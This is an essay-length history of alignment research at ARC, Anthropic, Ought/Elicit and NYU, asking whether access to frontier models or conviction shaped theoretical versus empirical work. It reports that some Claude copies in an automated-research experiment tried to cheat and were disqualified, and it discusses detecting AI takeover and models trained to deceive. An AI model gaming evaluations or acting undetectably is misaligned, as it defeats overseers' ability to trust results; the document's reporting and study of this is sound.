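ARC's tests of company models are also evidence that lack of access to models was not why it did theory. Within about two years of ARC's founding, OpenAI and Anthropic were letting its staff test models before release. But the companies set the terms, and a company probably has more reason to let outsiders look for dangers in a model than to let them retrain it. ARC might have found it much harder to get what an experiment on RLHF or amplification requires.

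ARC's spending on theory doubled as its evaluations team left, according to Siviq's figures, and ARC hired three more full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors. The theory team also began to run some experiments. It reported a few proofs of concept in 2023 and its first empirical paper, on estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models, in 2024. Both fit Christiano's 2021 plan to use experiments to test ideas that came out of the theory.

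### Estimating what nobody has seen

ARC kept its reputation for abstraction. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit at the invitation of Mike Winer, a physicist. The visitor had known of ARC since its founding as "unusually theoretical and abstract". People trained in physics and mathematics are also the most likely to enjoy such work, so skill probably helps explain who joins, whatever the reason for ARC's agenda. One ARC researcher wrote on the organization's blog that theory had advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since their first internship there in 2022.

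Much of that progress concerns what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate how often a model fails by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting the failures. This works badly for rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Mechanistic estimation instead starts from the network's weights and works out how its calculations will tend to come out. The principle is roughly that such an estimate should always be able to match the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computing, given a good account of what the network has learned. For very rare failures it might be far more accurate, because it doesn't depend on observing one.

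*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) presents the simplest version of the problem as a public contest. Contestants receive the weights of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 590,000 weights. They must design an algorithm that estimates the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve).

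The average output of each unit in the first layer can be calculated exactly, without running the network. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The total follows a bell curve centred on zero, so if its standard deviation is s, the unit's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and all depend on the same random numbers, which links them to each other. An algorithm can track the averages and the links between pairs of units and ignore everything more complicated, but the small errors this causes may build up over eight layers. Tracking more detail takes more computing. This trade-off already applies to ARC's own algorithms, and ARC is offering at least $100,000 in later rounds to anyone who can improve on them.

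The contest networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing. Training gives real models a lot of structure, and an estimator that ignores this structure will go wrong. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to move from random networks to trained ones. Researchers would watch a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would then calculate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure, and further training would reduce that probability. Winer stresses that this is his own view of the agenda.

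ARC is a long way from doing this. In the comments under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He would count success on ARC's AlgZoo models as a huge milestone. One of these models has only 432 parameters, while a frontier model has trillions.

The vault problem also comes back in a new form. A commenter asked how an explanation that no human can read would reveal that a model was misbehaving. Christiano replied that the estimator would never report that a model was trying to take over. But people could use it to estimate how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when a takeover begins. He concedes that this fails if the model acts in a way no investigation would uncover, as with a photograph that nobody ever looks behind. ARC would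 then need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, which he says still needs philosophical work.

Another commenter objected that a network's weights determine what it computes but not which parts of the computation count as serving people well. The same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what the person wanted. Christiano's proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it is limited to questions about outcomes that people would recognise as terrible, so it helps less with harms that reasonable people would dispute.

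### Christiano's return

After leaving ARC's leadership, Christiano worked in government for a time as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, while still advising the government one day a week. Jacob Hilton, who had been running ARC, stayed on as vice-president of research. ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations.

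In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presents the agenda as a backup plan. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is better than people at almost everything. ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, and many mathematicians and physicists take it for granted in their own fields. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, which he thinks has less than a 50% chance of being true. He hopes that if training can find a complicated behaviour automatically, a similar search can find its explanation.

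He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. His 50% estimate in 2021 answered a different question, whether anyone could come up with a convincing algorithm, while the 10% in 2026 is the chance that one small organisation could make its own approach work in time.

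Christiano thinks the AI safety community undervalues this type of work, but he wants only "a bit of effort" to go into fundamentally new methods. He now believes that most alignment research should go into building a scientific understanding of how models behave, which he says he underrated in 2016. He also gives one of the main arguments against joining ARC, which is that a technically skilled person might do more good by improving how companies use existing methods. In his view, developers have not pushed those methods to their limits, so a takeover may well result from careless use of methods that could have worked. One critic in the comments saw no technique in current use with any chance of scaling to superhuman AI. If that critic is right, the case for a new approach is stronger than Christiano suggests.

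Time is a harder problem. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. If it came that soon, a theoretical programme that still cannot explain a network with a few hundred parameters would have very little time to learn to explain frontier models. Christiano's response in August was that people will be short of attention when a crisis comes, so they should do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand. AI might also speed up the theory.

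That possibility has started to change the resources theorists need. One of the first people Christiano wanted to hire was an "automation lead", who would build tools for ARC's use of AI and "secure model and compute access". Language models can increasingly do ARC's technical work, and its researchers already rely on them heavily. In 2021 a theorist needed little more than a salary and good colleagues. If AI systems now supply many of the proofs and counterexamples, a theorist with better models and more chips may get further than an equally talented one without them. Access could then matter almost as much to theorists as to experimenters, and companies that keep their best models to themselves would have an advantage in both kinds of research.

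### Choosing to give up access

Christiano's career is hard to explain by lack of access. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He lost access when he switched to theory, as the incentive explanation would predict, but he gave up his position and the access that came with it in order to make that switch. Money does not explain the move well either. In 2022, ARC paid him nothing for what it reported as a 60-hour week as its president, while it paid its best-paid researcher more than $365,000.

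He made the same choice again in 2026. By then he had worked on evaluating frontier models for two administrations, and he says he passed up many other options to lead ARC. The fact that he still held this belief after several changes of employer is better evidence of his conviction than anything he said when he first left OpenAI.

His position was unusual, however, because he was well known in the field and ARC raised $4.5 million in its second calendar year. A new graduate who wanted to work on ELK could not count on either advantage, and may have needed to take whatever job was available. His case shows that someone with ample access could choose theory on its merits, but it is little evidence of how many others would have made that choice if they could have afforded to.

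He also kept his ties with the companies. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) said that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. The seat gives him a part in overseeing OpenAI's safety practices. It does not in itself give ARC the use of OpenAI's models for research, though OpenAI is one of the few companies able to supply what ARC's automation lead is supposed to find.

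The clearest comparison within ARC is between Christiano and Barnes, who had worked on the same debates at OpenAI and reached the same conclusion about obfuscated arguments. Christiano then looked for methods that would hold in the worst case, while Barnes built a team to test the newest models. Donors supported both. Their employer and their access cannot explain the difference, so the remaining explanations are their skills and what each thought most needed doing.

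## Anthropic: a company founded on the need for frontier models

Several people left OpenAI at about the same time as Christiano and founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, Christiano's co-author on the debate and amplification papers, who had led the push from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Christiano gave up access to frontier models to work on theory, but Anthropic's founders concluded that safety research needed such models and that they would have to build their own.

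Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out the company's approach in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They started from the premise that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. Researchers who wanted to make a general-purpose AI behave well used to have an excuse, because no capable one existed, but large language models had removed it by 2021. In their view, most other alignment research dealt with specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was "rather speculative and theoretical".

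This reasoning depends on timing as well as conviction. In 2019, Amanda Askell, the paper's first author, and Irving had together argued for studying debate using only human participants. Two years later, Askell was running experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Askell and colleagues shared the theorists' worry that extremely capable AI may differ in kind from current models. They proposed to align current models first, then study how well the methods held up as models grew. Repeated failures would at least show them which problems were hardest. Christiano rejects a method once he can tell a plausible story of how it fails, whereas Askell and colleagues wanted to find the failures by building the system.

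Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made the need for large models a reason for the company to exist. The full argument has five steps, and Anthropic leaves the last one unstated:

1. Safety research has to be mainly empirical, because there are too many possible AI systems and failures to work through by thought alone.
2. The experiments need large models. The most serious failures may appear only near human level, and methods such as debate do not work on small models. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, and to gather evidence if large models turn out to be very dangerous.
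3. Buying queries to a model is not enough, because researchers also have to fine-tune it and study its internals.
4. Safety researchers therefore need an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first.
5. Frontier models cost so much that this institution has to sell products to pay for them.

Without the step about products, the argument supports a research laboratory but not a company with customers.

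### Whether small models mislead

Askell and colleagues had already found one case in which large models behave differently from small ones. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant and placed it before the user's input. Small models usually did worse at tasks such as coding with the prompt, while large models did about as well with it as without it. A researcher with only small models would have concluded that making a model behave well makes it less capable.

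The researchers could see this because they had trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They learn more from such a series the closer its largest model is to the models they are worried about. This is probably Anthropic's best reason for working at the frontier.

The other arguments are weaker. In 2021 nobody had a system near human level, so failures that appear only at that level were a reason to prepare but could not yet be studied experimentally. Debate does need a capable model, as OpenAI's team found when it had to use handwritten digits. But a model that is good enough to debate can still do so after a better one comes out, and open models eventually reach the same level, so a patient researcher could wait for them. Outsiders can also look for evidence of danger, as ARC's evaluators did when they tested unreleased models, although they needed the companies'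 permission.

Anthropic's plans in 2023 also included work on small models. Its researchers had made progress reverse-engineering small language models. They planned to train dangerous tendencies such as deception into models too weak to do harm, since training them into a powerful model could be dangerous.

### Open models and paid queries

Researchers could not have run the 2021 experiments just by querying GPT-3. The prompt would have been too long for GPT-3, which could process only about 1,500 words at a time. The other experiments needed kinds of training that OpenAI did not offer its customers, and outsiders could download few strong models.

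Open models have since become much more useful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says in a footnote that the company uses open-weights models for every project in its fellows programme, which trains new safety researchers. The company chose the two models in that study partly because small models make experiments fast. It may also have security reasons for keeping its own models away from temporary staff. Even so, Anthropic evidently thinks a good deal of safety research can be done without frontier models like its own.

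A need for frontier models also cannot explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, where they had built GPT-3 and could retrain it. Only their demand for an institution that puts safety first gives them a reason to leave, and that demand is a judgement about OpenAI as an employer. Christiano and Amodei had the same access when they left but came to opposite conclusions about how much it mattered, so access did not cause the initial split. Access may have reinforced the split afterwards, since people who have spent years building large models have strong reasons to use them.

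### Who pays for the models

A nonprofit might have been able to afford Anthropic's early models. The 52-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, a little over a third of what GPT-3 took. That is roughly 270,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a leading chip at the time, running at 40% of its top speed. At $2 to $4 an hour, the run would have cost between $500,000 and $1 million. This rough estimate excludes salaries and failed attempts, but ARC, a nonprofit, raised $4.5 million the following year.

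Staying at the frontier is far more expensive. In *Core views*, Anthropic expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years. Even if chips became ten times cheaper, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost $100 million at the end. Few donors could pay for that repeatedly, so the unstated step about products becomes more convincing each year.

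Anthropic did not need customers at first because investors paid for the first version of Claude, presumably because they expected products later. Anthropic trained that model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic acknowledged that, under this strategy, research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. But too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Anthropic called the choice a balancing act and gave no rule for when the risk would outweigh the benefit.

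### How better grading improves the product

RLHF trains an assistant using a grader, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Askell and colleagues expected the assistant to improve roughly in line with its grader, because a model that cannot recognise a good result will have trouble learning to produce one.

If an assistant writes a program with a rare bug and the human raters miss it, the grader learns to give similar programs high scores, and training does not discourage the assistant from writing them. An oversight method that helps the raters notice the bug gives the grader more accurate examples to learn from, which gives the assistant a better training signal. The next assistant is safer to rely on, and customers will also pay more for it because they want programs that work.

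Better oversight can also save money. Askell and colleagues first trained graders on public records of what people prefer, such as votes on answers at the question site Stack Exchange. The graders then needed fewer purpose-made comparisons, which are expensive to collect. The researchers admitted that some of their results might help others build more capable AI without regard for safety.

Anthropic openly acknowledges the overlap. It uses the term "alignment capabilities" for RLHF, debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It says such techniques are often economically valuable, but need not be. For example, a method might be too inefficient to use in a product, or useful only with much stronger models.

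Conviction and commercial interest are both reasons to improve grading, so it is hard to tell from Anthropic's choice of experiments which one drives them. Work with no obvious use in a product is better evidence of motive. In 2023 Anthropic described its attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks as "a big, risky bet", and a company interested only in its next release would have had little reason to make that bet.

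### The critics and the company's reply

In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complains that the company never discusses anyone's incentives. He argues that its founders, funders and employees, and the company as a whole, will be under enormous pressure to speed AI up, and that if they expect to resist it, they need to explain at length why they will succeed. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to any safety work Anthropic publishes.

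Matuschak has found a real gap in the argument for frontier models. The argument depends on an institution that puts safety first, but acting on it leads that institution to raise large sums from investors who want a return. Anthropic gives reasons for needing the models but does not show that it would still put safety first while raising the money to pay for them.

Anthropic does reply to a narrower charge, that RLHF was never really safety research because it makes money. It says its researchers could not have developed Constitutional AI or their work on debate without RLHF, and that more honest models are more useful for studying alignment. It also argues that if alignment makes models more valuable, other developers will have a reason to invest in it. This partly answers Matuschak's question about other laboratories, which might copy a safety method because it makes money.

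None of this covers cases where safety and sales conflict, such as when an effective oversight method makes a model slower or more expensive. *Core views* does promise to let an outside organisation evaluate Anthropic's models, but the company still decides what to do about any danger the evaluators report.

### Research at $4 an hour

The cost comparison so far has covered research done by people. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research instead. They worked on weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measuring how far it surpasses the weaker model. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

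Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. Some copies tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

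The winning method came from experiments in which the strong model had only 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring, so the result may be weak evidence about other methods. But Anthropic had warned about this sort of failure in 2023, and outsiders could not have discovered this one because they cannot run the production system.

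*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the idea to ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see one another's scores and worked for up to 48 hours.

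The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about ten points.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

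In a fairer test of the value of human ideas, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. They did about equally well in both, so expert guidance made no measurable difference, at least on these problems.

The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent used about $4 of model time an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The ten main runs took at most 2,400 agent-hours, which cost less than $10,000 in model use, plus chip rental. The agents ran on a model that anyone can pay to query and experimented on models that anyone can download. A university group with a modest grant could have done the same, so automation may reduce the advantage of owning a frontier model.

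Another part of the study did need inside access. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the released version. Sonnet had been trying to improve results on such audits, so the score may overstate how well it did. If the method holds up, a company could use it on each new model before outsiders have seen the model.

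### Judging which research to do

In all these experiments, the agents could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are promising. That is plausible when every attempt gets a reliable score, but a researcher who has to choose one proposal for the next six months gets no such score.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models make that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. *TASTE* kept only ratings that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 remaining pairs. Baig and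 colleagues estimated that another human expert would agree on 77%.

Both figures are uncertain. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The human figure is estimated by combining scores from different people, because for many pairs no second researcher had rated both proposals. For the pairs where a second researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

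Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for agents. This kind of judgement therefore does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities, though 92 pairs are too few to rank the models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that models have a similar weakness in AI research more generally. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas. The score measures how closely proposals resemble the work people chose to do, so a good idea that nobody else had would not count.

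Human judgement is not a firm standard either. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement between researchers at only 53% before the discussions. They needed the discussions and a lot of filtering to find pairs on which experts mostly agreed. This shows how hard it would be to train a model to have good taste.

Automation has therefore favoured work that can be scored, and much of oversight research can't be. Chen and colleagues give scalable oversight and ELK as examples of tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike the ten tasks they chose. Weak-to-strong generalization could be scored only because the experimenters knew the right answers. They could not have calculated the score for a model that really did know more than they did.

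Some theoretical work can be scored, however. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists contests like ARC's white-box challenge among the tasks that suit AI agents, alongside resistance to jailbreaks and small training problems. Theorists and experimenters therefore both have a new reason to prefer questions whose results can be scored. As frmsaul points out, people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and it is much harder to score whether a method will keep working on smarter models.

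## Ought: a nonprofit that moved from human experiments to a product

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the nonprofit Ought, came from a university laboratory at Stanford, unlike the founders of ARC and Anthropic. Ought never had a frontier model of its own. Stuhlmüller wanted machine learning to help people with questions where success can't be tested quickly, such as which career to choose.

Ought studied factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into small parts that people or machines can answer separately. Ought's *Progress Update* (2018) describes the parts as work for agents who "don't know the big picture". Iterated amplification relies on breaking questions up this way, so it will fail on any question that can't be split.

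Like OpenAI's debate team, Ought at first used people in place of models. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that it also tried GPT-2, with help from Jeff Wu, later first author of OpenAI's book summarization paper. Their system split questions into parts, searched Google for the parts and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of a standard set of questions. On estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, GPT-2's way of splitting the question matched a person's only 15% of the time.

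The human experiments became unwieldy. In one design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest with a new judge. One of these contests ran for more than two months, used 22 people and 195 assignments, and never produced an answer. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments, and Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

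### One step of an argument per judge

Ought then ran a smaller experiment. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), William Saunders, Owain Evans and colleagues tested whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones if each person saw only one step.

An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The employee then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats".

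Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotation and 200 of rebuttal. Nobody was supposed to see the review or the other steps, but many judges worked on several steps of the same argument. Ought threw out judgments from people who said this had influenced them.

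At least four people rated each step. The researchers took a fixed percentile of the ratings and compared it with a threshold. Ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, have a 25th percentile of 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. If any step failed, the whole argument failed.

Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. One-level arguments, which gave a judge the claim and a few quotations, scored 65%, too close to 69% to show a difference. The experiment therefore gave little reason to think that splitting an argument further helps, which is the question that matters most for amplification.

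Even the 69% is generous, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 59% and nine false claims got through. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one case, the review on Ebert's site described immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered through the review and did not fit into a short quotation. In another, the subclaims seemed to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad, when the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is missing.

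Ought proposed letting the second expert argue in their own words and using larger trees of simpler steps. These changes might have fixed both cases, but it is less clear that they would help with a review whose opinion comes across over a whole paragraph and isn't stated in any one sentence. OpenAI's book summaries had a similar problem.

The experiment took 2,722 judgments, about 56 per review, and each judgment came with a written explanation. If a judgment took five minutes (my assumption), the total is about 227 hours, not counting the time of the experts who read the reviews and built the arguments. This was a lot of work to check short arguments about texts roughly a page long.

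Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, commented under Evans's announcement that the results did not seem conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought's *Updates* list no later experiment of this kind. The team gave part of an answer in *AMA Ought*, an online question session in August 2022. The team said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often could not tell whether factored cognition had failed or they had picked a bad test of it.

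### GPT-3 and Elicit

Ought took up forecasting in November 2020, a few months after GPT-3 went on sale. It then built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers and answers questions about them. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users by the end of 2021 and about 10,000 by August 2022.

Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who had joined as chief operating officer in 2019, made the safety case for this work in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They preferred systems that work through steps people can understand and check, rather than systems trained only on how good the final result looks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gave long-range forecasting as an example. Nobody can wait decades to score a forecast, so raters will reward one that looks good, and a model may learn to appear systematic while reasoning badly. A person who checks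 the assumptions and evidence separately has a better chance of noticing the bad reasoning.

*The Plan for Elicit*, from April 2022, promised that supervising the process would improve reasoning in the short run and alignment in the long run. If that was right, the same work could serve both Ought's users and its safety research.

One participant in the question session objected that the parts of such a system might themselves be misaligned, and that the whole might be very good at pursuing the wrong thing. Ought answered that the parts could be smaller models with narrow tasks, which are easier to test, and that people could then combine the parts they knew to be sound. It still expected to do some training of whole systems on results, but thought that doing less would help. The film reviews are a reason for caution, because judges had missed logical gaps inside single steps.

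*Iterated Decomposition* describes how the team put the idea into practice. A developer writes a simple program that calls a language model several times, runs it on papers with known answers, finds the call that went wrong, and splits or rewrites that step. One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and asked a GPT-3 model about it. It was right about whether a placebo was used in 71% of 48 trials and described the placebo correctly in 5 of 20. The new program asked about every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on whether a placebo was used to 98%. To describe the placebo, it gathered several relevant paragraphs and got 13 of 20 right.

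The developers had also copied their own way of reading a paper by listing the groups in the trial, describing each one, and asking whether any looked like a placebo group. This added almost nothing to the first score. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, but only 10% on the descriptions. The team also raised accuracy in judging whether participants had stuck to their treatment from 53% to 70%, and in answering questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%.

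These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence about oversight. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the task helped mostly because the models of the time used long documents poorly, so a better model might not need the help. They also always had the correct answers to debug their program against, whereas amplification is meant for cases where nobody can check the output.

The work did show how much a small nonprofit could do with limited access. The team queried OpenAI's model and fine-tuned open ones with 3 and 11 billion parameters. One method relied on OpenAI's service reporting the probability of each word along with the model's text, and Ought would have lost it if OpenAI had stopped reporting those probabilities. The team used them to score how likely it was that each paragraph did not mention the answer, then kept the paragraphs with the lowest scores. On the question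 about treatment, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%.

### From donations to investors

Donors had paid for all of this. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $525,000 in 2018, $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020 (*Ought — General Support (2020)*). In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in donations, including the 2019 and 2020 grants and $900,000 from Christiano.

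Ought's staff remained small. Open Philanthropy's first grant was meant to support up to four additional employees. Five people did the research for the film-review experiment, and two more built the software. *Iterated Decomposition* has seven authors, all from Ought. One of them, Maggie Appleton, had joined in August 2022 as Ought's first product designer (Appleton, 2022, *Joining Ought*).

By July 2022 Ought had also received $5 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, which removed one of the largest sources of money for AI safety.

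In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Three board members with no stake in the new company, Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision. They thought that Elicit, which could raise money and grow, was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and that the shares Ought received made the sale a good financial decision for the charity. Elicit raised $9 million and took on most of Ought's staff. Ought expected to do very little for several years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

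The company has grown quickly since. Elicit reported 200,000 monthly users in 2023 and 400,000 in February 2025, when it also reported raising another $22 million from investors who valued it at $100 million. In 2026 its customers include drug and medical-device companies. Elicit searches 138 million papers, helps with systematic reviews, and has an agent that writes reports. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes the recurring tasks Elicit added in September, such as updating a summary of new cancer research every Monday.

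### What remains of the oversight research

Elicit still presents its work as relevant to safety. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller and Byun describe supervising the reasoning process as part of how the product works. *Shape the future of research*, an Elicit recruitment page, argues that alignment matters commercially because customers pay for truthful answers. But none of the jobs it advertises is specifically in alignment or oversight. The posts about AI safety on Elicit's blog date from 2023 and early 2024, and later posts are about planning, reasoning and tasks that are hard to verify.

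Its recent published research is mostly about how well the product works. Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, found that Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of the relevant papers on a biomedical benchmark, against 40.3% for the next-best service. This is a good result for a search tool, but it doesn't bear directly on factored cognition.

UBC Wiki, a guide hosted by the University of British Columbia, says it is unclear what happens inside Elicit's "black box". AI Search Evidence Wiki reports that Elicit's results have varied when people repeated a search, and that it has missed more relevant studies than completed evidence reviews did. Elicit attaches a source to every claim, which lets readers check what is in a report but doesn't help them notice a study that Elicit never found.

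A commercial product is a weaker test of oversight than it may seem, because customers who pay for a literature review often can't tell what it left out. Like RLHF raters, they may therefore reward flawed work.

### Belief or money

Ought may have needed a product to pay for its research. The board gave fundraising as a reason for the sale, though it did not mention the collapse of FTX, which had made donations harder to find. In August 2022 the team was still trying out donations from Elicit's users, and thought that balancing research against the product would be harder if Ought were a for-profit. Thirteen months later most of the staff worked for a for-profit, and I suspect money was part of the reason.

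But Ought planned to build something before there was any shortage. In its account of its 2018 grant, Open Philanthropy already expected Ought to become more "application-driven" over time, depending on its results. In February 2020, before GPT-3 was on sale and just after raising $3.8 million, Ought called itself a "research-product hybrid organization". In the 2022 session, the team said real users helped it choose which tasks to study, and that it simply liked building things. It also doubted that it would be making a product if it were working on ELK. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders*, published by Ought that November, argued that people had to build real systems to find out whether safety ideas work.

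Ought could probably have paid for its experiments without a product. *Iterated Decomposition* required a few salaries, queries to a commercial model and some fine-tuning of small models. Donors were already funding ARC's model evaluations, and ARC raised slightly more in 2023 than Elicit did. Donors might have given Ought less, but nobody has published what they offered. The record therefore suggests that Ought built Elicit out of conviction, but does not settle whether Elicit became a company because of conviction or money.

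Better models can explain why Ought and OpenAI's safety team both switched from people to models at about the same time. Ought's switch came soon after GPT-3 went on sale, and its belief in factored cognition had not changed, which suggests an effect of access, but OpenAI's team had never lacked access. Better models don't so easily explain why Elicit now publishes so little on oversight, since today's models are far better suited to testing it than those of 2020. A more likely reason is that Elicit has paying customers, who want better searches and reports.

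## University groups and outside researchers: limited chips and limited access

When Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) began studying debate, it went straight to experiments, starting with people in place of models, as OpenAI and Ought had. This does not fit the idea that poor access pushes researchers into theory, because that effect should have been strongest at universities. University researchers had no frontier model of their own and, unlike Elicit, no customers to pay for the use of someone else's.

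### Debates about short stories

The group first tested whether written arguments help a reader without time to read the whole text. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters. They added one to three short quotations and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to search the story and choose. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

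The quotations made the judges more accurate, but the arguments gave them no further help. Parrish and colleagues thought one reason might be that the writers worked independently, so neither side pointed out the flaws in the other's case.

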